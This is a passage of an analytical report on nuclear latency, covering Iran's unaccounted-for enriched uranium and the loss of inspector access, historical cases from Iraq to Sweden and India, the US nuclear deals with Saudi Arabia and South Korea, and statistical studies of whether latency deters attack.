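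Many officials think the 60% uranium is still in tunnels at Isfahan. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency suspected a considerable amount was there (Murphy and Götz, 2026, *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan*). In June he spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stock had not moved (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). But satellite images from early 2026 had shown regular traffic at the tunnel entrance, and a truck could carry the whole stock in a few dozen cylinders. On 18 November Grossi said that the agency could not tell where Iran's unverified material was or what had happened to it.

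Diplomats believe that the enrichment plant Iran declared on 12 June 2025 is in the same tunnels, but the IAEA has never seen it. The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency reports that in February 2026 it offered to examine the plant's design elsewhere, such as at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran (IAEA (2026)), but Iran did not arrange this. If the plant has working centrifuges and the uranium is close by, Iran could enrich for a bomb without moving the material where satellites could see it. Nobody outside Iran has shown publicly that the plant has working centrifuges.

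Between the wars, inspectors visited every undamaged nuclear site at least once, except an unfinished power station at Karun. By the autumn of 2026 they could enter only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel and matters little for a breakout. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association expects the council to take no action, because Russia and China voted against the referral and hold vetoes (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). After the previous referral, in 2006, the council demanded that Iran halt certain nuclear activities and then imposed sanctions.

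Iran has set several conditions for letting inspectors back. Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In November a deputy foreign minister demanded a permanent end to the war, and Iran, China and Russia asked in a joint statement for credible guarantees against further attacks. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

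A compromise over the stock has also become harder to find. Iran's security chief insists that its enriched uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Iran could still dilute the uranium at home, as the June memorandum proposed. But on 21 November, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called giving up the uranium a "red line". Nine days earlier, Trump had suggested that he did not need a deal.

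Some of Iran's leaders want to leave the NPT. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, urged the government to consider withdrawing and to revise its defence doctrine, according to the Russian news site The Insider. The same article cites a New York Times report that growing numbers of clerics and officials want Iran to drop its pledge not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors have already lost almost all their access, so withdrawal would change little for them in practice. But it would remove Iran's legal obligation to let them return, and other governments might well interpret the notice of withdrawal as an announcement that Iran intended to build a bomb.

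### How an attack can hide a program

A longer breakout can leave other governments less time to respond if it is also harder to detect. Before June 2025, Iran could have produced material for a bomb in less than a week, but IAEA inspectors were visiting its plants almost daily. If a breakout took six days and inspectors noticed after two, other governments would have had a response window of four days. Suppose, as an illustration, that the attacks lengthened the breakout time to six months. If Iran then began a breakout at a secret site and outsiders took eight months to find out, they would have no response window.

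Once there is a gap in the IAEA's record of a stock, inspectors have to find and measure everything again. That could take a long time for material under rubble, and if they found less than 440.9 kg, they would have to decide whether the rest was buried, spilled or stolen. The record of centrifuges already had a gap from 2021, so the strikes worsened a loss of knowledge that Iran had begun. According to the Jerusalem Post, Grossi was already complaining in November 2021 that Iran would not let inspectors into a centrifuge workshop at Karaj.

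Intelligence services still watch Iran closely, and the strikes of 2025 suggest that Israel knew a great deal about Iran's program. But satellite images of a truck at a tunnel entrance cannot show how much uranium it is carrying, and a spy's report is difficult for other governments to check. Inspectors can measure the uranium and give every government the same figure.

Iran says that inspections put it in danger. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian outlet ABNA24, argues that the United States can obtain what inspectors learn and use it to choose targets. Both attacks began the day after the IAEA criticized Iran, first in a board resolution on 12 June 2025 and then in a report circulated on 27 February 2026. The attacks must have taken months to plan, so this timing does not show that the criticism caused them. But Iran has some reason to worry about disclosing the exact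 location of uranium that the American president has threatened to bomb.

The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) replies that openness is the surest protection against attack and that nothing in the NPT suspends inspections in the meantime. The legal claim is well founded, and Grossi has said the same. The claim about protection is weaker, since Israel bombed plants that inspectors had been visiting almost every day. A defender can answer that Iran had not been fully open, because it had cut back monitoring and left questions about undeclared material unanswered.

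The threat of attack also gives Iran a reason to build underground. Eslami says Iran does so for protection, not secrecy, but a plant deep inside a mountain is hard to inspect from outside either way. In late November the Institute for Science and International Security reported unusually fast construction at a fortified mountain site near Behjatabad, 62 km from Isfahan. The institute thinks the site may be for missiles but cannot rule out a nuclear purpose, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع*. On 26 November Trump said any new campaign would certainly hit another underground complex, at Pickaxe Mountain near Natanz. Iran says it does no nuclear work there, and the IAEA has never had access to check, according to VTC News' *Mỹ đối mặt nguy cơ đóng cửa chính phủ*.

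### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Israel had bombed nuclear reactors twice before. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor outside Baghdad, before it began operating. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, disputes the widely held view that this attack proved a single raid could end a weapons program. The paper draws on Iraqi sources that became available after the American invasion of 2003.

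Braut-Hegghammer finds that before the raid Iraq was drifting towards a nuclear weapons capability without an organised program. Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been there to notice an attempt. The raid led Saddam Hussein to set up a secret program with far more money and staff. Its scientists turned to enriching uranium, which was slower and more difficult for Iraq than making plutonium in a reactor. A decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

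Saddam might have expanded the program even without the raid. Hal Brands and David Palkki, in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), use captured Iraqi records to argue that he already wanted nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, partly so that Iraq could fight a conventional war against Israel without fear of Israel's bombs. If so, the raid changed the method and urgency of the program more than its aim. Both accounts are consistent with the view that Israel gained time, because Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed then stopped Iraq.

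The raid on Syria's reactor at Al Kibar in September 2007 had a better outcome for Israel. No public evidence shows that Syria tried again. It had depended on North Korean help to build the reactor and had no large nuclear industry that could build another. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018, and its silence made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to avoid retaliating. The civil war that began in 2011 then gave his government more urgent problems.

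Iran in 2025 was more like Iraq than Syria, and more advanced than either. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article on the lessons of Iran's program, counts skills as well as technology as part of latency and puts Iran near the upper end. Israel could destroy Osirak in Iraq and Al Kibar in Syria because each was a single unfinished building. Iran had trained thousands of people, knew how to make its own centrifuges and already held highly enriched uranium. Bombing could destroy plants and kill some of the specialists, but it could not return Iran to Syria's position in 2007.

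### Competing lessons from Iran

Many analysts conclude that latency does not deter. Israel and the United States attacked when Iran's breakout time was less than a week, and attacked again when nobody could account for ten bombs' worth of uranium. These analysts reason that Iran would have needed months to turn the material into a weapon and could not use it to retaliate in the meantime, so a short breakout time gave its opponents a reason to strike early. Trump has long described preventing an Iranian bomb as the purpose of the 2026 war.

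The attack on Iran is strong evidence that latency alone does not protect a state. It is much weaker evidence that latency never deters anyone, because attacks that did not happen leave little trace. Israel had threatened Iran's nuclear plants for well over a decade before 2025. Iran's latency may have contributed to the delay, or American objections and Iran's conventional defences may explain it. In October 2024 Israel struck Iran's air defences and missile factories, according to CFR's *What Are Iran’s Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?*. The main attack followed within eight months, which suggests that Iran's conventional weakness mattered.

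On another view, latency is safe only when the state can reassure its rivals that it will not build a bomb, and they can reassure it that restraint will keep it safe. Both kinds of reassurance failed with Iran. Iran enriched uranium for which it had no convincing civilian use while cutting back inspections. The United States left the nuclear deal even though the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying, and both wars began during negotiations. Nobody bombed Iran's enrichment plants while all sides were keeping to the deal. Japan has far more bomb material and far better inspections, and it has never faced such an attack. But Japan is also an American ally and would probably be safe from an American attack even with poorer inspections, which limits what the comparison shows.

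Those in Tehran who want a bomb conclude that Iran took most of the risks of a weapons program and stopped before it got the protection. North Korea tested a device in 2006, and no one has attacked it since. Iran's parliamentary speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said on 29 November that Iran needed "sustainable deterrence" to end the threat of war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *طهران تشترط إدانة الهجمات لاستئناف التفتيش*. He did not openly call for nuclear weapons.

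Their argument leaves out the months between a decision to build a weapon and its completion. Israel knew so much about the program that it might well have discovered the decision and attacked during that time. North Korea also had protection before it had a bomb, because it could shell Seoul, and Iran lacked that protection. Nuclear weapons also do not prevent every attack. Iran fired many ballistic missiles at Israel in October 2024, although Israel is generally believed to have nuclear weapons. A bomb might still have deterred a war on the scale of the one in 2026, and Iran's leaders probably give that possibility the most weight.

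Supporters of the strikes argue that force delayed Iran's nuclear program in a way that talks could not. *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, says the strikes did more to set back the threat than diplomacy ever did, "at least temporarily". It points out that Iran has no operating enrichment plants for the first time since 2006, whereas important limits in the 2015 deal would have expired between 2029 and 2031. A government that expected Iran to wait for those limits to expire and then expand its program could reasonably prefer damaging the program to allowing it under the deal.

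The deal's record is evidence against this. Even by the less generous calculation, the deal kept Iran at least seven months from a bomb's worth of material, and inspectors could confirm that Iran was complying. Iran did not produce the 60% enriched uranium that made the strikes seem urgent until three years after the United States withdrew. That uranium probably survived the strikes, and the attackers were back at war within nine months. Force clearly destroyed more centrifuges than diplomacy removed, but whether it delayed a bomb for longer is unknown, because that depends on uranium and machines that inspectors cannot see.

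If inspectors could measure Iran's uranium stock and count the surviving centrifuges, they could largely settle how long the strikes delayed the program. Those measurements would not show whether latency had ever deterred an attack. To answer that, historians would need records of what Israeli and American leaders feared in the years when they held back, and of whether better inspections would have changed their minds in 2025. They would also need to know what Khamenei expected from his 60% uranium and whether he ever considered building a bomb. Historians of Iraq waited more than twenty years for comparable records, and got them only because the government fell.

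## South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil and other states that held or sought the option

Most latent states have taken a different path from Japan or Iran. Argentina and Brazil kept their enrichment plants and opened them to each other's inspectors. The United States stopped Taiwan and South Korea from developing nuclear weapons, and Sweden let its option lapse. India used plutonium from a research reactor to set off a nuclear explosion. South Korea and Saudi Arabia are now asking the United States to agree to plants they do not yet have.

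### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s, military governments ran Argentina and Brazil. Both refused to join the NPT, which they considered discriminatory, and claimed a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Argentina was building a reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, and in 1978 it secretly began an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Brazil bought a full set of fuel plants from West Germany in 1975, under safeguards, and then started a secret parallel program. Its navy developed centrifuges, and its air force dug a shaft about 300 metres deep at Cachimbo, in the Amazon region, that was suitable for a nuclear test.

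American pressure did little to stop this work. A 1978 law barred nuclear exports to countries that kept any plants outside safeguards, but Argentina built its Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant anyway. Argentine officials said they built it because they had lost American fuel, which was a convenient excuse.

Argentina and Brazil began to reassure each other before either became a democracy. In 1979 they settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 they signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. Argentina told Brazil's president about its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu shortly before announcing it in 1983, and Brazil gave Argentina similar notice of its own enrichment in 1987. Their civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, then toured each other's most sensitive nuclear plants. In 1990 both countries renounced nuclear explosives, and in 1991 they created a joint inspection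 agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

The nuclear authorities of Brazil and Argentina each keep accounts of their country's material and send them to ABACC in Rio de Janeiro. ABACC checks the accounts against inspections by specialists borrowed from both governments, who each inspect plants in the other country. The top post in its secretariat alternates between the two nationalities. Under a four-way agreement that took effect in 1994, the IAEA inspects the same plants, often jointly and with shared seals and cameras, but draws its own conclusions. This protects other countries in case the two neighbours cover for each other. If one country seriously breaches the founding treaty, the other may suspend or end it.

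An Argentine engineer who has worked on enrichment is hard to fool when inspecting a Brazilian enrichment plant, and his government will believe him more readily than it would a foreigner. Still, ABACC had an easier task than a similar agency would have in the Middle East, because Argentina and Brazil had no serious territorial dispute after 1979 and had not fought each other since the nineteenth century. Rodrigo Mallea, Matias Spektor and Nicholas Wheeler brought former officials together for *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (2015), and the officials recalled a shared resentment of American controls as well as mutual suspicion.

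Brazil kept its latent capability after the settlement and still enriches uranium at Resende. In 2004 it refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges there, saying that it had to protect their design. A compromise let them examine the pipes and valves but not the machines. According to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026), Argentina and Brazil are the only American nuclear partners that have not adopted the IAEA's Additional Protocol. The main group of nuclear exporters accepts a regional safeguards system such as theirs as an interim alternative to the Protocol when a state wants to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology.

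### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's government began planning for a bomb after China's test in 1964. In 1969 it bought a Canadian heavy-water research reactor, a type that makes weapons-grade plutonium efficiently, and later built a small reprocessing laboratory. Taiwan depended on the United States for arms, protection against China, and fuel and equipment for its power reactors, and American officials used that dependence as leverage. In 1976 Taiwan promised not to reprocess spent fuel, and the following year the United States made it close the laboratory and give up its separated plutonium.

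Taiwan resumed sensitive nuclear work in the 1980s. David Albright and Andrea Stricker, in *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* (2018), describe the aim as the ability to build weapons "on demand", with a short breakout time instead of an arsenal. Washington learned the details from Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, who fled to the United States in January 1988. Within months Taiwan permanently shut its research reactor. Although inspectors had access to the reactor throughout, American officials might have waited much longer for proof without Chang.

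South Korea's President Park Chung-hee started a nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s, when the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its 60,000 troops from the country. He ordered a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor, Canada linked its own reactor sale to the French plant, and South Korea cancelled the order in January 1976. That May, the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, warned his Korean counterpart that a weapons program would put the entire relationship under review. Some work continued until Park's assassination in 1979. His successor, Chun Doo-hwan, badly needed American recognition after seizing power, and he ended the program.

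In 2004 the South Korean government admitted that its scientists had done a few nuclear experiments without declaring them. They had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to 77%. The quantities were far too small for a weapon. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

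The United States also tried to stop Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, but failed. France backed out of a reprocessing plant there in 1978 under American pressure, and the United States cut off aid in 1979. But Pakistan was already developing centrifuges with designs that A.Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and the United States restored the aid after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because it wanted Pakistan's help. Pakistan also relied less on American protection than South Korea did. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that threats of sanctions work mainly on states that depend on the United States, and that many of these states give in before sanctions take effect or never start a program. Counting only the sanctions that were imposed would therefore understate their effectiveness.

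### Sweden

Sweden was neutral and had a stronger industrial base than Taiwan or South Korea. Its defence research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and by the late 1950s military planners were discussing an arsenal of about 100 small weapons for use against a Soviet invasion. The civilian program suited these plans because Sweden intended to run heavy-water reactors on its own natural uranium, and such reactors can produce plutonium suitable for weapons.

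Sweden's governing Social Democrats were divided. Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first leaned towards a bomb, but the party's women's federation campaigned against one. The party compromised by postponing the decision and permitting only research into protection against nuclear attack. Officials interpreted that mandate broadly, so some weapon-related work continued. Over time, the armed forces grew reluctant to give up aircraft and ships for a bomb, and the public turned against it. American light-water reactors with cheap enriched fuel also made the Swedish heavy-water design look expensive. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and ran down the remaining research in the early 1970s.

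Thomas Jonter's *The Key to Nuclear Restraint* (2016), which draws on declassified Swedish records, gives weight to both domestic debate and American policy in explaining why Sweden did not build a bomb. The United States offered reactor fuel on condition that Sweden use it peacefully, and did not need to make threats. Sweden never finished the plants that would have given it a short breakout time. When Wohlstetter's team estimated in 1977 that Sweden was within a year of a bomb, hardly anyone in Stockholm was still trying to keep the option open.

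### India

India had a civilian reactor and a reprocessing plant, and neither was under inspection. Canada had supplied the CIRUS research reactor in the 1950s and the United States had supplied its heavy water, both in return for promises of peaceful use. The deal predated the IAEA's safeguards system. India opened the reprocessing plant at Trombay in the mid-1960s, with some American technical help, and so had separated plutonium several years before it had a bomb.

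China's nuclear test in 1964 created demand in India for a bomb. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri allowed scientists to study an underground explosion and sought a security guarantee from the nuclear powers, but did not get one. Indira Gandhi's government declined to sign the NPT in 1968. During the 1971 war with Pakistan, the United States sent an aircraft carrier into the Bay of Bengal. In September 1972, according to later accounts by participants, Gandhi told her scientists to build the device. They exploded it on 18 May 1974, with no warning from American intelligence. The final stage therefore took about 20 months, with plutonium already available and several years of design work done.

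India called its 1974 nuclear explosion peaceful. It did not assemble deliverable weapons until the late 1980s, and it did not test again until 1998. George Perkovich's history *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999) emphasises Indira Gandhi's domestic position and the scientists' ambitions, because the government had made no plans for a nuclear force. The threat from China explains why India wanted the option, but it explains the long pause after 1974 less well.

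India's 1974 nuclear test changed how other governments treated latency. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main nuclear exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sensitive sales. The United States became far more suspicious of reprocessing plants in South Korea and Taiwan.

### The limits of these histories

These cases are not independent, because India's test helped cause the pressure on Seoul and Taipei. They are also a small selection from the 32 countries that have at some point had latent capacity, and historians have chosen them mostly for memorable events such as a test, a reversal or a treaty. Less eventful cases, such as the Netherlands, which has enriched uranium for decades, rarely get much attention. The selection affects the conclusions. American pressure looks almost irresistible if Pakistan is left out, but when it is included,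 the result depends on how much a state needs the United States. Nobody can tell from so few selected cases how often latency leads to a bomb. The statistical studies in the next section try to estimate this using many more countries, but with much less detail about each.

The motives are also uncertain because the records are uneven. Gandhi apparently gave her 1972 order orally. Sweden has opened much of its archive, so accounts of its decision describe committees and party quarrels in detail. Accounts of Taiwan's decision rely largely on American documents and one defector, and they emphasize American pressure. The contrast between a Swedish decision made at home and a Taiwanese decision made in Washington may partly reflect which records are available, although Taiwan did depend on the United States.

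### South Korea's talks with Washington

South Korea operates 26 power reactors and imports all their fuel. Under its current agreement with the United States, revised in 2015 and due to expire in 2035, it may enrich uranium to below 20% with written American consent. The United States has never given that consent, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US begin nuclear talks on Seoul’s submarine, fuel-cycle bids*. Reprocessing also needs American approval, and the newspaper describes commercial reprocessing as prohibited. South Korea also promised to have no enrichment or reprocessing plants in a 1992 declaration with North Korea, which the North has long since broken.

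In a joint fact sheet of 14 November 2025, the United States supported a "process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, as quoted in Yonhap's *FM, US energy secretary reaffirm need for progress on uranium enrichment*. This support does not change the existing agreement. Seoul wants standing approval so that it does not have to ask each time (Yonhap's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026)). The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that the United States does not intend to transfer enrichment technology, so South Korea would have to develop its own or find another supplier.

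In the fact sheet, the United States also approved South Korean nuclear-powered submarines. These need a separate agreement because the civilian one excludes military uses, according to Reuters' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*. Seoul plans to launch the first by the mid-2030s and to use low-enriched fuel. Standard IAEA agreements let a state withdraw nuclear material from normal inspection for naval propulsion, so a submarine program could create a stock of material that inspectors check less often. Brazil, which is also building a nuclear submarine, has been negotiating with the IAEA over how to monitor the fuel.

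The two governments held their first talks on 2 and 3 June 2026 and then made little progress. South Korea's National Security Office admitted that delays to the country's promised $350 billion of investment in the United States had held up the security discussions (Ji, 2026, *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*). The fact sheet does not legally tie those discussions to the investment. At a briefing in Seoul, an American official saw opportunities for cooperation on enrichment and reprocessing but said that "a lot of issues" remained, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. As of November, South Korea had no new right to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

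Washington's leverage has changed little since 1976. The United States still provides military protection and controls consent to fuel-cycle work, but it now offers that consent as part of a trade deal.

### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has no power reactor and no means of making bomb material. It plans to build two reactors of 1.4 gigawatts each, and in 2023 its energy minister said it wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", partly for export. In July 2026 it signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States.

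The U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation deal allows enrichment if both governments agree in writing after a two-year joint study, first to 5% and then, after a second study, up to 20%. American officials have described the deal in confusing ways, and President Trump wrote that there would be no enrichment. The text does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology, and it bars the transfer of certain data, such as centrifuge designs. Two side letters remain secret. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the joint study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years.

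The limits on enrichment levels would do little to lengthen a breakout. A plant to fuel the two planned reactors would need roughly 300,000 SWU a year of capacity. Once rearranged, it could start from natural uranium and do the 4,800 SWU of work for a first bomb in about six days. A South Korean plant that met a tenth of that country's needs would be about the same size. In both countries, safety would depend on who controlled the machines and how soon inspectors noticed a change.

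American officials have reportedly considered a "black box" enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, which Americans would run and Saudi staff could not enter. This might keep the technology secret, but it would not stop the Saudi government from seizing the plant. If the government could not repair the centrifuges, however, it might not be able to keep them running for long.

Inspection is the weaker part of the deal. Instead of the Additional Protocol, Saudi Arabia accepted a special arrangement under which the IAEA can visit "covered sites" at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if inspectors are already there. FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), which opposes the agreement, points out that this gives no access to undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association reads the text similarly. A secret plant would almost by definition be outside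 the covered sites, so the arrangement does not address the problem the Additional Protocol was written to solve.

American agreements with four countries compare as follows.

| Country | Enrichment | Reprocessing | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | No case-by-case American consent | American consent given in advance | In force |
| South Korea | Below 20%, with written consent that Washington has never given | Needs American consent | In force |
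| United Arab Emirates | Given up | Given up | In force |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 5% after a study and written agreement, up to 20% after a second study | Needs American consent | Not required |

Menton notes that the United States has 26 nuclear cooperation agreements in force. Only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet what Americans call the "gold standard", under which a partner gives up both enrichment and reprocessing and accepts the Additional Protocol. Most agreements therefore fall short of the standard, but leaving out the Additional Protocol is more unusual.

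The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced a resolution to block it on 15 October (*Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). In early December the Senate had not yet voted, and congressional aides expected a close result, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. The deal takes effect after 14 December unless both chambers reject it, and Trump could veto a rejection. Trump has said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, but the text contains no such condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects the agreement to come into force but warns that the next Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, could obstruct it.

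### Whether latency spreads by example

*US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), a Korea Times editorial published days after the Saudi signing, argues that if Saudi Arabia can be considered for enrichment, South Korea cannot reasonably be refused. It adds that Seoul reportedly wants authority comparable to Japan's. It also says that South Korea has consistently complied with safeguards, which overlooks the experiments the country admitted in 2004.

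These comparisons do not explain why South Korea wants the plants. Park tried to buy a reprocessing plant when American troops were leaving, more than a decade before Japan received its advance consent. The November 2025 fact sheet came eight months before the Saudi deal was signed. The government now cites fuel security and reactor exports, and President Lee Jae Myung rejects a South Korean bomb. North Korea's arsenal and doubts about American protection give many voters another reason, and polls regularly find that around 70% favour having nuclear weapons. Seoul would want to negotiate even without Japan's example, which mostly gives it a good argument.

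Iran's influence on Saudi Arabia is more direct. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible", and two foreign ministers have made similar threats. But these statements are mainly about matching an Iranian weapon. The closest thing to a claim for equal latency came in 2015, when Prince Turki al-Faisal, a former intelligence chief who held no office, said Saudi Arabia would want whatever the nuclear talks gave Iran. Riyadh officially bases its claim to enrichment on its NPT rights (J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*) and presents the program as a way to diversify its energy supply.

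Saudi Arabia has little economic reason to enrich uranium. It has no reactors to fuel, its uranium deposits are "severely uneconomic" according to a joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, and most countries find it cheaper to buy enriched uranium abroad. This makes it more plausible that the kingdom wants to hedge, or at least to match a rival's status. It may also value the deal because it ties the United States to the kingdom for 30 years. It has also sought protection through a mutual defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan.

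Example alone has not spread latency widely. Japan has reprocessed fuel openly since 1977, yet most countries with power reactors still buy their fuel. Saudi Arabia and South Korea each have a dangerous neighbour and need the consent of their patron, the United States, which has recently become more willing to give it. Suppliers' decisions may therefore spread latency more than neighbours' examples do. The Emirates' agreement with the United States lets it seek new terms if a neighbour gets better ones. If the Emirates used that clause after the Saudi deal took effect, that would be clearer evidence of spread than anything in the editorials.

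The Saudi terms may also affect Iran. Matthew Bunn of Harvard told NPR (*Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*, 2026) that Iran would be less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not have to. Trump has suggested that Iran should suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years. The Arms Control Association expects Iran to resist a long suspension if Saudi Arabia could have enrichment technology after two years. Two years is only the length of the study, and a plant would take much longer, but Iran could still cite the two-year figure in negotiations.

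## What statistical studies find about latency, deterrence and attack

Statistical studies can include every latent state, even uneventful cases such as the Netherlands. The main studies use much the same data on enrichment and reprocessing plants but reach different conclusions about whether latency protects a country from attack. Much of the difference comes from how they measure latency and which countries they compare.

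### How the data define a latent state

*Almost nuclear* (2015) introduced the list of enrichment and reprocessing plants that many later studies use. Fuhrmann and Tkach began with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, because a country without one was very unlikely to attempt either enrichment or reprocessing. They then searched trade journals, IAEA records and other sources for each country. They included a plant if construction had started and at least two independent sources confirmed it, even if the plant never worked. The 2015 article covers 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012, and the version Fuhrmann later posted has 253.

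About 40% of the plants in the 2015 article were laboratories, and the rest were split equally between pilot and commercial plants. About 60% had a military use, meaning they served a weapons program, made bomb material or involved the armed forces. The number of plants in operation peaked in 1987 at 99, spread across 22 countries.

In their statistical test, Fuhrmann and Tkach give a country a score of one in any year in which it has at least one enrichment or reprocessing plant running and no nuclear weapons, and zero otherwise. Romania, which had a single plant, gets the same score as Japan. Iran would score one whether its breakout time was a year or a week. A state that shut its last plant would drop to zero even if it kept a large stock of highly enriched uranium.

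Yugoslavia shows how hard it is to decide which plants should count. It could separate only small amounts of plutonium in a laboratory, and Fuhrmann and Tkach suggest that other researchers could reasonably leave such countries out. But Yugoslavia's government thought the laboratory was enough to support a threat. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann recounts that in 1977 a senior Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it.

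The list may also omit secret plants, since 21 of the 31 countries built at least one. In a lecture on his later book, *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann said he could not be certain of having found every case, though he had shown the list to other specialists and compared it with a declassified CIA inventory from the 1970s. He was least confident about recent years, for which few documents are public.

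Bradley Smith and William Spaniel, in *Introducing ν-CLEAR* (2018), replace the yes-or-no score with a continuous estimate of nuclear proficiency. Older indexes simply added up a country's capabilities and gave each the same weight. Smith and Spaniel use a statistical model like those that examiners use to mark tests whose questions differ in difficulty. A simple model of this kind has the form:

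Chance that a country has capability j = 1 / (1 + exp(aj − bj × proficiency))

aj is high for a capability that few countries achieve, and bj is high for one that sharply separates proficient countries from the rest. The model estimates these numbers and the countries' scores together, using data on which countries have which capabilities. It also gives each score a margin of error, which a simple count of plants does not have.

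A continuous score can distinguish Japan from Romania and show a country improving gradually. But it isn't measured in units of time, so it cannot replace an estimate of breakout time. A broad nuclear industry may also raise a country's score without giving it a quick route to bomb material. The plant count is cruder but measures more directly what makes a state latent. Neither measure includes the size of a country's uranium stock, which accounted for most of the change in Iran's breakout time.

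### How many latent states built weapons

Ten of the 31 countries on the original list went on to build nuclear weapons. Whitlark and Mehta count 32 latent states, of which ten obtained weapons, 17 had a weapons program but never obtained weapons, and five never had a program. Fuhrmann's book lists 33. Some scholars count 13 nuclear-armed states instead of ten, apparently because they include Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons but did not build any.

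Ten of the 32 latent countries in Whitlark and Mehta's count obtained nuclear weapons, but that share, about a third, is too high as a guide to what latent states usually do. Five of the ten are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which built their early plants to make bombs and did not stop at latency. Of the other 27 countries, five obtained weapons: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. That is just under one in five, and only North Korea has done so since about 1990.

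The number of countries that tried to build a bomb and gave up is harder to establish. Whitlark and Mehta count 27 latent states that had a weapons program, ten of which succeeded. Fuhrmann thinks that countries fully committed to a bomb seldom give up, with Iraq the main exception, and that most apparent reversals were by governments that had been hedging all along. If he is right, many of the 17 unsuccessful programs were never determined attempts to build a bomb.

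Even the group of five without a program is open to dispute. Whitlark and Mehta put Spain in it, with Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands. But Spanish scientists secretly studied a bomb under Franco, and Fuhrmann cites a 1987 report in *El País* that Spanish officials regarded their latent capacity as a powerful deterrent against countries in North Africa. Reclassifying Spain would change the total by only one, but with so few countries, a few such decisions can change a statistical result.

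### Two opposite answers on deterrence

Fuhrmann and Tkach tested whether latent states were less likely to be the target of a militarized dispute, which means a threat, display or use of military force by another state. They used every pair of countries in every year from 1945 to 2000. Each pair appears twice a year, once with each country as the possible challenger. Their model has this form:

Chance of a dispute = Φ(b0 + b1 × target's latency + b2 × challenger's latency + other factors)

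The function Φ turns the sum in brackets into a probability between zero and one. If b1 is negative, latent targets face fewer disputes than similar countries without latency.

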